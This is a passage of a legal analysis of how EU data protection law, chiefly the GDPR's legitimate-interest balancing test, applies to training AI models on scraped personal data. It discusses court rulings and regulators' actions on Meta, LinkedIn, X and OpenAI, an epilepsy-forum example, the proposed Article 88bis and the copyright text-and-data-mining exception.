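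Tsakiliotis also objects that consumers often accept the practices of dominant companies as normal, so an unfair practice can become a "reasonable expectation" by spreading. He adds that nobody can examine the expectations of each person in a scraped dataset, so whoever applies the test has to treat them as one group. He thinks the test becomes absurd if everyone with public data is told they should have expected AI training, whatever the context in which they published. The criterion is still useful where a platform has made a clear promise to its users, because a developer can check that promise before collecting data.

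### Safeguards that count and safeguards that don't

A developer that would fail the balancing test can try to change the result with mitigating measures. The CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) requires additional measures for scraping. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), expects developers to pass significantly more often if they filter the data, replace identifying details with codes, publish lists of scraped sites, offer opt-outs and limit memorisation.

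In its opinion, the EDPB does not accept measures that the GDPR already requires as mitigating measures. Suppose a developer encrypts its training data, as the law may well require, and this lowers the chance of a harmful leak from 10% to 2%. An authority estimating the likelihood of harm will take the encryption into account and weigh a risk of 2%. If the developer also claimed the encryption as a mitigating measure, it would be counting the same eight-point reduction twice. It would also be claiming credit for obeying the law, which every other compliant company could do too.

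Wery reports that the final guidelines include safeguards required by the GDPR in the balancing test. This can be reconciled with the earlier position if a required safeguard counts once, as part of the estimated impact, and only a voluntary one can count as a mitigating measure. The EDPB's summary of the final guidelines does not settle the matter, because it refers to "(additional) measures", with the adjective in brackets.

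It can also be unclear which measures are voluntary. In the draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB lists pseudonymisation and the exclusion of certain websites under data minimisation, which is a legal duty, and again among the mitigating measures. A developer that leaves out dating sites cannot be sure whether this counts in its favour in the balancing test or only meets a legal duty.

An unconditional opt-out goes beyond the law, because the legal right to object comes with conditions. It can change the result of the balancing test because training harms some people much more than others. Suppose 1,000 people have written on a website, and 950 hardly care about AI training while 50 would mind very much. If those 50 opt out before training starts, the developer loses about 5% of the text but avoids most of the harm. Announcing the opt-out also makes the training less surprising to those who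 stay.

An opt-out only works if people hear about it in time. The EDPB therefore suggests waiting for a reasonable period between collecting the data and using them. A Cologne court counted an opt-out in Meta's favour in 2025, but Meta could notify its own users. When a company scrapes posts from other companies' sites, the people who wrote them may never have heard of it, yet they would have to find its opt-out list and tell it which posts are theirs.

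Output filters are more controversial. They stop a finished model from displaying personal data, and the EDPB includes them among possible measures at the deployment stage. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the filtered data stay in the weights, so the authority weighs the company's effort instead of the effect on individuals. The objection is right about people's control over their data, which a filter does not restore. But it would go too far to conclude that filters have no effect on individuals, since much of the harm comes from other people reading the data. A filter does little for a model whose weights anyone can download, however, because whoever runs the model can switch the filter off.

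### Objecting after the balance

Even if the balance favours the developer, each data subject may object under Article 21 of the GDPR on grounds relating to their particular situation. The developer must then stop processing that person's data unless it shows "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. This second weighing concerns one individual, and the developer needs a stronger reason than before. A woman hiding from a violent former partner could object to training on posts that mention her new town, even if the training is acceptable for everyone else.

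In practice, people can use the right only if they know about the training. The GDPR normally requires a controller to inform people individually, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. PPC Land reports that the EDPB would apply this exception to twenty years of forum and social media posts without direct identifiers, but not to a closed group of 5,000 people whose recent messages came with full names and email addresses.

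The timing of an objection also matters. If a person objects before training, the developer can leave out their posts. After training, the developer may have to retrain the model or try machine unlearning, a set of techniques meant to remove particular information from a model. The EDPB suggests letting people report cases where a model repeats their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and test whether unlearning fixes it.

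If a company had no legal basis for the training, authorities can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing only part is not possible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or even the model, as long as this is proportionate. The unlawful training may also affect the lawfulness of later uses of a model that still contains personal data, including uses by another company that failed to check where the model came from. But the GDPR does not cover running a truly anonymous model, so such a model may be used lawfully even if it was trained unlawfully.

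### The ban on sensitive data

Some personal data cannot be processed on the basis of legitimate interest alone. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal a person's health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, along with a few other categories. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but legitimate interest is not one of them. A developer therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, and a socially valuable purpose or better safeguards cannot make up for a missing exception.

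The ban on processing sensitive data would rule out most web scraping if applied strictly. Tsakiliotis reads *Meta* to mean that a single sensitive item brings a whole dataset under the ban. Any large collection of web pages contains many such items. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but the CJEU requires proof that the person clearly and deliberately meant to make it available to the general public. Tsakiliotis concludes that legitimate interest is usually an unsuitable basis for training on scraped sensitive data.

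The EDPB draws on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment about search engines, for a possible limit to the ban on processing sensitive data. A search engine cannot check every page for such data before indexing it, so the CJEU applied the ban only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally, if the developer takes measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data.

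According to PPC Land, the processing must resemble a search engine's in relevant respects, the developer must not be seeking sensitive data, and such data must be genuinely difficult or impossible to detect in advance. A developer that meets these conditions must then filter out sensitive data, exclude websites that typically contain it, delete any that gets through as soon as it finds it, test during development whether anyone can extract such data, and monitor the model's outputs after release.

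The comparison with search engines is weakest on removal. A search engine can delete a link immediately without changing the rest of its index, so it makes sense to let it remove links on request. A developer cannot delete one person's diagnosis from a trained model in the same way. If the EDPB keeps the analogy in the final guidelines, how well developers filter data before training will matter a great deal.

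### A developer scrapes an epilepsy forum

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant that answers questions about living with epilepsy. It plans to scrape a forum where 30,000 members have written two million posts since 2006. Anyone can read the posts without an account. Most members use nicknames, but many mention their town, employer or hospital, and some write about their children's seizures. The forum has no robots.txt file, and its terms do not mention AI.

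The company can easily establish its interest. Helping people with epilepsy manage everyday problems is a lawful and specific interest, and it is real if the company has begun the project. An interest in "future health products" would be too vague and probably speculative.

The company next has to show that it needs the posts. Medical leaflets explain what a drug does, but they rarely describe how people cope with losing their driving licence. The company could train a version on synthetic posts, and neurologists might rate 79 of its 100 answers as useful, against 85 for the version trained on real posts. If the alternative has to work "just as effectively", the six-answer difference makes the real posts necessary. Under Maduro's standard, the neurologists would also have to say whether 79 is adequate, and if it is, the company could not use the forum posts.

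The company does not need all of the forum's data to train its assistant. It can leave out usernames and the section where members discuss politics. If posts from the last ten years produce equally good answers, it cannot justify using older ones. The company should also consider asking for consent. It has no contact with the forum's 30,000 members, but the forum's operator does, so they are easier to reach than the people who wrote a billion web pages.

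Several factors weigh against the company. Employers or insurers could use a diagnosis against someone, and a nickname combined with a town and a hospital may be enough to identify a person, especially if the assistant can search the web. The children never chose to write anything. The forum was open and nothing prohibited scraping, which counts somewhat in the company's favour, but members were writing for other patients and nobody told them to expect it. Many of the people in the data could benefit from the assistant themselves, which makes the company's case stronger than usual on that factor. Even so, the company seems unlikely to pass the test without further safeguards.

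The company could add several safeguards. Suppose it removes all posts about children and tests the model for memorised passages. The operator emails every member, and the company waits three months and deletes the posts of anyone who opts out, without asking for a reason. If 2,400 members opt out, the company loses 8% of the contributors, probably including many of those who minded most. An authority would ask how many emails reached a working address, because silence from an abandoned account isn't evidence of its owner's wishes. If most arrived, the authority might reasonably accept that the balance now favours the company.

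The company still cannot rely on legitimate interest to scrape the forum, because the posts are health data. It chose the forum for that reason, so it cannot call the collection incidental and rely on the reasoning about search engines. A member's failure to opt out is not explicit consent. A member who posts a diagnosis on an open page under their full name may have manifestly made it public, but this is far less clear for someone who writes to fellow patients under a nickname. The exception also does not cover a husband whose wife describes his seizures.

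A developer of a general-purpose model would find it no easier to use these posts. Under the draft guidelines, it should exclude websites that typically contain health data, even if its crawler finds the forum by chance. But the epilepsy company has the operator's mailing list, so it could ask members for explicit consent and train on the posts of those who agree, after removing what they wrote about other people's health.

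## How regulators and courts have struck the balance

Regulators and courts have applied the legitimate-interest test, or similar tests, to several plans for AI training. Some companies went ahead after adding safeguards, and others had to stop. Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne explained at length how it weighed the competing interests in a 2025 case about Facebook and Instagram posts.

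### Meta's plan in the Cologne court

On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI model on what adult users had made public on the two platforms since opening their accounts. This included profile pictures, comments, photos, videos and activity in public groups. Meta also planned to use people's exchanges with its AI, but the case did not cover those. Training was due to start on 27 May.

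A consumer organisation from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction on 12 May. The court refused it on 23 May (15 UKl 2/25), four days before the start date. The judges had time for only a provisional assessment. Meta had to show that it met the test, but in urgent proceedings its factual claims only had to be more likely true than not.

Meta said it wanted to offer an assistant that knew regional customs and could chat, help plan a holiday and draft texts. The judges found this interest specific enough, and also real and present because Meta was about to begin.

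At the necessity step, the consumer organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's exchanges with the AI. The court saw no alternative that would reliably work as well. One reason, highlighted by the law firm Loschelder (2025), was that training needs more data than anyone can reliably anonymise in full. The court also considered scraping the open web, which some legal writers regard as the most effective way to collect training data, but found it more intrusive because Meta's safeguards would not protect the people who wrote those pages. A company that scrapes strangers' websites therefore can't simply rely on this ruling.

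The consumer organisation also wanted Meta to show that it needed every single item of data. The court refused to set requirements that nobody could meet, since the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interest can justify AI training. This reasoning is fair for single items, but the EDPB's position does not settle whether a particular dataset is too large. The judges could still have asked whether Meta needed everything since a user joined or only the last five years.

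### What decided the balance

The court regarded the intrusion as limited mainly because the posts were already public. Anyone could read them and search engines could find them, so training was unlikely to cause a user new trouble at work or among friends. But the court also saw other risks, because a model may memorise personal data and repeat it to an unpredictable number of people, the model's workings are hard to explain, and Meta could remove data from it only to a limited extent after training.

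Meta had taken steps to reduce these risks. It removed some identifying details before training, although both sides agreed that this did not make the data anonymous. Users could also make their posts private or object to the training. They had about six weeks to do so, and Meta notified them by email and in its apps. The consumer organisation reported cases in which the objection form had failed, but the court relied on a sworn statement from Meta that the form worked, apart from ordinary errors.

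The judges then decided that users could first have expected their posts to train an AI model on 26 June 2024, the date on which Meta had originally planned to start. Meta had announced that plan on 10 June 2024 and postponed it after regulators objected, but from then on its intention was clear. Before that, many users did not know what training an AI meant, and Meta's terms of use prohibited outsiders from scraping the platforms. The court also held that AI companies' scraping of the web does not determine what people can reasonably expect. That partly answers Tsakiliotis's worry about unfair practices that spread, though Meta could still create an expectation by announcing its own plan.

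For posts that users made about themselves after that date, the court decided in Meta's favour because of the expectation. For older posts, it relied on the right to object and gave Meta's interest considerable weight, citing the EU's goal in the AI Act of becoming a world leader in safe and trustworthy AI. This is hard to reconcile with what it had just said about the newer posts, where it accepted that Meta's project served mainly commercial purposes. Meta's interest was the same in both cases, but the court described it as more important for the older posts, where Meta's position was weaker.

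People who appear in other people's posts had the least protection. If a friend has posted a photo of you, only the friend can object. Nobody can object on behalf of a school's or sports club's page, which may show children. The court acknowledged this but still found for Meta, because it considered the remaining intrusion fairly slight. A detail that occurs once in a very large dataset will probably not reappear in the model's answers. Meta also told the court that it would leave deleted data out of later training rounds, so its influence would fade.

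The court considered only how training affects the people in the data and excluded harms from what others might do with the finished model, such as disinformation and manipulation. It held that these harms were not yet foreseeable enough and that people could take action against them separately. The EDPB, by contrast, invites authorities to consider misuse. If courts follow the Cologne court on this point, someone else will have to consider those harms before a model's release.

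### Two prohibitions that the court read narrowly

The weighing would not have mattered if a fixed prohibition had applied. The consumer organisation relied on two.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, bars Meta from combining personal data from Facebook with personal data from Instagram without the user's consent. The court held that "combining" means linking data about the same person, as in building a profile, and that putting partly de-identified posts from both platforms into one unsorted training set did not qualify. Some German scholars read the rule more broadly, and the court acknowledged that the rule's purpose, to stop dominant platforms from exploiting pooled data, supported their reading.

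The ban on processing sensitive data was a greater obstacle, because Meta's dataset was certain to contain some, and the CJEU had said that a single sensitive item can be enough to trigger the ban. The court applied the exception for data manifestly made public to what users had posted publicly about their own health or politics. That exception could not cover what they had posted about other people, so the court drew on the CJEU's search-engine case and held that the ban applies to such data only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove it. The court reasoned that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in the EU, which the legislature could not have wanted when it passed the AI Act.

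A person who doesn't know that a neighbour once mentioned their illness on Facebook will never make such a request. The German data protection lawyer Flemming Moos thinks the ban should be limited somehow, but says the court's argument is on "thin ice" (Moos (2025)). The judges said that in full proceedings they would have to consider referring the question to the CJEU. Until the CJEU answers it, the ruling is one appeal court's provisional view.

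### Hamburg and Schleswig

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who took part in the Cologne hearing, accepted that Meta's interest was legitimate and that the training was necessary in principle. He had doubts about especially intrusive details, such as car number plates and credit card numbers, but the court said Meta's de-identification resolved those doubts.

The commissioner also disagreed about the date, arguing that users could expect the training only from about 27 May 2025, when it was due to begin. He saw a fundamental difference between AI that improves a service people already use and a separate model that anyone can use. The court accepted this distinction for older posts but kept its own date, eleven months earlier. On the commissioner's date, training on almost everything Meta had collected by the time it began would have been unexpected, and the balance would have depended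 entirely on the safeguards.

In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig refused another request for an injunction against the same training, from a Dutch foundation. It held that the matter was not urgent because the foundation had waited too long after Meta's announcement. The refusal therefore does not support the Cologne court's view of the balance. Moos notes that the Schleswig judges disagreed with the Cologne court about sensitive data. They also thought that if a model can output personal data, it must contain them.

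Under these two cases, opponents of a training plan have very little time to challenge it. If they wait for evidence of harm, a court may refuse urgent relief, and the model may have been in use for years before an ordinary case reaches judgment.

### Ireland's practice

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. It usually influences their plans without a formal decision. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies present new products before launch and officials point out risks while the design can still change.

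Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including language models, facial recognition and age checks (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. A deputy commissioner told a conference that AI now makes up a quarter of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and that generative AI accounts for 79% of that share (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

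The most common fault was informing people poorly. According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), 72% of supervision decisions involved transparency. Some companies relied on notices that were hard to find, were not written for users, or belonged to features that people never opened. Others deliberately withheld information, for instance because fraudsters might evade a detection system they knew about. The DPC accepts that companies can believe such reasons are legitimate, but insists that telling people afterwards does not make up for failing to tell them before the processing.

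Regulatory review can change a company's plans, as it did with LinkedIn. In March 2025 the company told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it would start training generative models on its EU members' data in November. According to the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), officials raised concerns about transparency, the amount of data, sensitive data and users under 18. LinkedIn then used fewer types of data from a shorter period, improved its notices, and strengthened its measures to keep minors' data out. It also added filters for pages and groups where people share sensitive information, including trade union content. The Cologne court did not press necessity questions of this kind, such as whether training needed data from so long a period.

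The DPC says it considers further intervention over LinkedIn's training unnecessary for now, but has neither approved the training nor found it compliant. Others may read more into such restraint than the DPC intends. In the Meta case, the Cologne judges noted that the DPC had not prohibited the training and treated the DPC's position as consistent with their own.

X, formerly Twitter, gave the DPC its legitimate-interest assessment while developing its AI model, Grok. In July 2024, the DPC learned of a problem with the mitigating measures, and it then went to the High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts. IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* records this as the DPC's first use of its power to seek such an order. X agreed to suspend the processing. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024) reports that the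 case ended in September 2024, when X promised to keep to that undertaking permanently.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) took a firmer line on private messages on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train models on material from email and messaging services, obtained through AI agents, which are programs that can read a user's messages and act on the user's behalf. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the DPC calls such training "a serious intrusion" and says that it does not comply with the GDPR. The companies have promised not to train on this material.

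One concern is that a message involves at least two people. If you connect an agent to your inbox, it can read your sister's messages to you, and she probably doesn't know the agent exists. An opt-out offered to you doesn't protect her. People in other users' Facebook photos were in a similar position, but the Cologne court could point out that those photos were already public.

The DPC has not published an assessment weighing the companies' interests against this intrusion, and its statement is a regulator's position, not a court judgment. The DPC was more cautious about sensitive data such as health records, which companies may use for training only if they comply fully with the GDPR. Several companies have agreed not to use such data, and talks with the companies continue.

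### Italy, Brazil and Canada

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. Among other violations, it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The fine therefore penalized OpenAI for not doing the assessment in time, and does not establish whether the benefits of training would have outweighed the harm to individuals. OpenAI challenged the fine in court in Rome. By the time of the decision, the company had set up its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Italian authority passed the file to the DPC to handle any continuing violations.

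In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' posts or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais. Brazilian law lets companies process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, but this basis does not cover sensitive data. The authority said that users' posts could include such data, that users had received too little information, that objecting to the use of their data was too difficult, and that children's data were at risk. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude minors' accounts for the time being.

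Canada's federal privacy law allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Regulators and courts consider how sensitive the information is, whether the organisation has a genuine need and the use meets it, whether a less invasive method exists at comparable cost and benefit, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the gain. These questions closely resemble the European ones, but the Canadian requirement applies even if people have consented.

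The Canadian privacy commissioners applied the appropriate-purpose test in 2021 to Clearview AI, a company that had scraped more than three billion images from the web to build a facial recognition tool for police. Clearview argued that the photos were public. The commissioners found that people had posted them for different reasons, and that putting everyone in a permanent police line-up was not an appropriate purpose. British Columbia's commissioner later ordered the company to stop collecting images of people in the province, and the province's Supreme Court upheld that order in December 2024.

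### Whether like cases end alike

Regulators and courts have been more consistent in their outcomes than in their reasons. Meta's plan to train on public posts led to nearly the same arrangement in Brazil and Europe, with direct notices, an easier way to object and some protection for minors. Brazil's regulator first ordered a halt, while in Europe Meta itself postponed the plan after the DPC and others objected. LinkedIn's plan ended in a similar arrangement.

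X also wanted to use public posts, but it had to stop because of problems with its safeguards. The case is consistent with the others if what matters is whether safeguards work when training begins. Clearview is harder to reconcile with them, because its images were as public as Facebook posts. However, its tool was built to identify people, which an assistant does not need to do. Public availability seems to help a company only if the new use does not make people much easier to find or recognise.

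This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because bodies that consult one another tend to agree even if the first of them was wrong. The DPC handled the European cases of Meta, LinkedIn and X, and it had asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models that guided later decisions. The Cologne court then relied on that opinion and on the safeguards that regulators had negotiated with Meta. Where judges and regulators worked through the details separately, they differed about the date at which to judge users' expectations and about sensitive data. Either point could change the result for a large share of a dataset.

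### How often the weighing stops a project

In Ireland, the usual result is more safeguards. The Data Protection Commission's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), an application for a privacy award, mentions 97 recommendations to companies including Google, Apple, OpenAI and TikTok, all for changes before processing began. The number is a poor measure of how much protection people gained, since a recommendation might reword a notice or remove ten years of posts.

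Complete stops are harder to count. X's undertaking and the promises about private messages are clear cases, but a company may also drop a plan after an awkward meeting without anyone announcing it, and a company with a very doubtful plan may avoid a voluntary process altogether. The share of projects stopped among those the DPC reviewed would therefore be a poor estimate for AI training in general.

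Negotiation has advantages. LinkedIn changed its dataset before training, when the change was easy and could still help its members, while a fine several years later would have left the data in the model. But officials and company lawyers who have spent months improving a plan will naturally ask what would make it acceptable, and may spend less time on whether it should happen at all. The private-message case shows that the DPC can still reject a plan, at least where the intrusion is obvious and large.

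### What follows from self-assessment

The provider makes the first assessment, and often nobody else reviews it. The DPC can check whether a provider has applied the balancing test correctly, as one of its commissioners confirmed in April 2026 (Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*), but only if it learns of the plan and has the staff to examine it.

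When regulators examined a case closely, companies usually had to change their initial proposals. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, Meta had to update its legitimate-interest assessment and other documents, its filters, and its objection forms. X ended up in court even though it had a written assessment. Several companies had been willing to train on private messages, which the regulator considers clearly unlawful.

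Regulators concentrate on large and controversial projects, so we can't infer from these cases how often companies get the balance wrong overall. The cases do suggest that a mistake is more likely to go unnoticed when a company wrongly decides that it may use some data, because the people harmed may never hear of the decision. A company that wrongly decides against using data loses money, which gives it a strong reason to reconsider.

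The people who write the assessments work for the company that wants the data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, collected the experience of companies' data protection officers in a paper. One of its stated aims is to emphasize that legitimate interest is often the most appropriate basis for AI training (CIPL (2025)). The officers may be right, and they know the systems better than any regulator, but their experience is poor evidence of whether an independent assessor would reach the same results.

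The Cologne court held that Meta's training could be lawful even if the company had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a separate risk study that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Failing to carry one out can lead to a fine, but a court may still approve the company's plan based on arguments the company first worked out for the hearing.

Companies supply much of the evidence on whether their safeguards work. The DPC required Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked in October 2025, and LinkedIn to do so within five months of starting training. By then each company would have trained a model on the data, so a finding that too few people had seen the opt-out notice would come too late for people whose data was already in the dataset.

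## When the legislature settles the balance in advance

Under the GDPR, each company that trains a model on personal data weighs the interests itself, and often nobody checks the result. A legislature could instead weigh them once, for everyone, and write the outcome into a statute. EU copyright law already does this for the automated analysis of texts. EU governments now want to add a clause on AI to the GDPR, and the clause's critics and defenders disagree about whether it would also settle the balance in advance.

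### What a fixed rule saves and what it costs

The American legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A numerical speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance how fast is too fast. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was unreasonable for that road and weather. For Kaplow, the difference is when the law's content is decided. The legitimate-interest test is a standard in this sense.

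Writing a rule takes a lot of work, since lawmakers have to study a whole class of cases before any arises, but applying it is usually easy. Under a standard, every company pays lawyers to predict what a court would decide, and every court has to repeat the analysis. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be better for conduct that is frequent and similar each time, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. AI training is hard to classify because it is both frequent and varied.

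Suppose 1,000 companies a year want to train on personal data, and a careful assessment costs each of them €60,000, or €60 million in all. A rule that permits the training might cost €10 million to draft and €5,000 per company to follow, for a total of €15 million in the first year and a saving of €45 million. But the rule also permits projects that careful weighing would have stopped. If there are 50 of these, the rule is worth having only if they do less than €900,000 of harm each on average. Poor assessments strengthen the case for a rule, because if companies assess themselves so leniently that weighing would have stopped only 25 projects, the break-even figure doubles to €1.8 million.

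Predictability alone does not determine which rule lawmakers should adopt, because a rule that forbids training without consent would be as easy to predict as one that permits it. The EU already bans some uses of AI outright. Lawmakers can also add exceptions for children or medical records, although each exception makes the rule harder to draft and follow.

A rule can also make someone answerable for the result, because voters can punish lawmakers, while a company's assessment usually stays in its files. This is an advantage only if the lawmakers considered both sides, and the history of the AI clause gives some reason to doubt that they did.

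### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its Article 88c would have allowed controllers to rely on legitimate interest when they needed personal data to develop or operate AI. It kept an exception for cases where the data subject's interests prevail, especially if the data subject is a child. It also required safeguards, including data minimisation, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. That right would have been a gain for data subjects, who now have to give grounds relating to their particular situation in order to object.

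The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with joint opinion 2/2026 on 11 February. They cautiously supported the aim of simplifying the law but warned that some of the changes could weaken privacy protections (Werner, 2026, *EU Data Authorities Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*). The EDPB had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can justify AI training, so companies did not need Article 88c to rely on it.

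The member states negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU, and at first they moved away from the Commission's text. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the removal of several proposed changes to the core of the GDPR, such as a new definition of personal data. In comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia said Article 88c raised concerns about technological neutrality, the principle that the GDPR applies in the same way whatever technology a controller uses. The second compromise draft, dated 15 April, explicitly opposed the article. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported this in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

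Five months later, in September, the clause reappeared under a new number, Article 88bis, in a leaked draft from Ireland, which had taken over the Council's presidency in July. ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's exclusion for children and its protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object.

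*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a text on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), but the campaign group noyb counts Germany among the AI clause's supporters. Both accounts can be right, because the vote was on the whole package and Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

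The clause could still change or disappear. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Parliament's camps still disagreed widely in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

### Whether the clause decides the outcome

In KIberblick's paraphrase, Article 88bis bases its permission on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f).

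Max Schrems, whose complaint led to the *Schrems* judgment, founded noyb. The group's statement on the agreed text, noyb's *AI* (2026), warns that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful and that AI companies' commercial interests "would generally trump" users' fundamental rights, even for people who have never been customers and for data they entered decades ago. KIberblick replies that the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).

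The reported wording supports KIberblick's reading. A company that relies on Article 6(1)(f) through Article 88bis would still have to pass the necessity and balancing steps. If governments had wanted to remove the weighing, they could have created a seventh legal basis for AI or stated that the interest in AI prevails. Rudl also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note from June, also records the Commission's assurance that the package would preserve the same standards of fundamental rights protection. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that when governments agreed on their position in October, the Irish minister Helen McEntee promised "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". Politicians have obvious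 reasons to describe their proposals this way, but a judge would find little in these statements to suggest an intention to abolish the balancing test.

The group's criticism is also inconsistent. Its September statement on the leaked draft, noyb's *KI* (2026), warned that companies would no longer have to weigh interests in each case, but also predicted that the weighing would favour AI in almost all cases. If companies did not have to weigh interests, there would be no result to predict.

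The prediction about results is the stronger of these claims. Lawyers usually assume that a legislature wants each article it adds to have some effect. Companies can already rely on legitimate interest, so Article 88bis has to change something else. At the least, it would settle that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which regulators already mostly accept. ETUCE fears a larger effect. It acknowledges that the balancing test would remain, but sees a risk of a "legislative presumption" that AI processing has significant value for society, which would tilt the balance against students and teachers.

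The Cologne ruling on Meta makes this fear plausible. The judges cited the AI Act when they gave Meta's interest extra weight, although the act does not regulate the balance between Meta and its users. A GDPR article that names AI development would give a court a much more direct reason to do the same. It could change the outcome in close cases, but probably in few others.

Such a presumption would also cover too much. A hospital's tumour detector and a shop's advertising tool can both be AI systems, though the public has far more to gain from the detector. Schrems expects companies to invoke the clause for any project with "some 'AI' component". But a researcher who analysed the same data with simpler statistics might not be able to, and technological neutrality is meant to prevent that kind of unequal treatment.

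The two sides also disagree about the clause's safeguards. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and to the general duty in Article 24 to take technical and organisational measures. According to noyb, these references add nothing because both articles already apply. KIberblick reads the text as extending both articles to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. This would be a small extension, because Article 21 currently lets people object, on grounds of their own situation, only to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. But a company that scrapes the web normally relies on legitimate interest, so noyb is right that people in scraped datasets would gain nothing from these references. They would also lose the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed.

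### If the clause did fix the result

Even if noyb's reading prevailed, courts could still examine the balance. Under the building M5A case, member states may not fix the result for a whole category of data. That rule does not bind the EU's own legislature in the same way, but the legislature must respect the Charter, and the CJEU can strike down a disproportionate law, as it did in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

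The court would then ask the four proportionality questions about the statute instead of one company's plan. Necessity would probably be the difficult one. Lawmakers could have chosen a milder version by limiting the permission to particular purposes or keeping the unconditional right to object. To defend the broader version, they would need evidence that the milder ones would do much less for AI development. According to noyb, the Commission used a fast-track procedure without a fundamental rights assessment, so lawmakers might not have much evidence.

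The Council's proposed exception for sensitive data is closer to a true rule. KIberblick reports that such data may be in a training set only as an incidental residue, so a developer may not collect them on purpose. A developer that finds any must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

This exception does not require anyone to weigh the model's value. The company that wanted to scrape an epilepsy forum could not rely on the exception, however many patients its assistant might help. The exception would also improve on the Cologne court's solution, because a developer that found a post about a neighbour's illness would have to act without waiting for the neighbour to ask. Someone would still have to judge when deletion is technically impossible and how hard a developer must look.

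### The balance that copyright law has already fixed

The EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let people copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Rightholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, for example in a machine-readable form on a website.

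A court applying this exception does not consider how badly a developer needed a particular novel or how much its author stands to lose. A scraper can check for an opt-out automatically, with almost no effort. The rule disadvantages authors who have never heard of the opt-out, because developers can mine their work even if the authors would have objected strongly.

Lawmakers wrote the exception before chatbots were widely used, and it is disputed whether it covers training language models. The question reached the CJEU in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian case about news articles that Google's Gemini chatbot presumably used to answer questions. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the court but does not bind it. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on these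 articles. He discusses them anyway, but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

In Szpunar's view, training reproduces protected works, so a developer needs either permission or an exception. He then applies copyright law's three-step test, which limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. He finds no such conflict or prejudice, which points towards an exception broad enough to include training.

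To decide whether prejudice is unreasonable, a court has to compare rightholders' losses with the purpose of the exception. It considers rightholders as a group, so an individual author cannot escape the exception by proving an unusually large loss. Judges may also weigh interests when a statute is unclear. On the separate question of how chatbots use news articles in their answers, Szpunar argues that his interpretation "ensures a fair balance between the rights and interests at issue".

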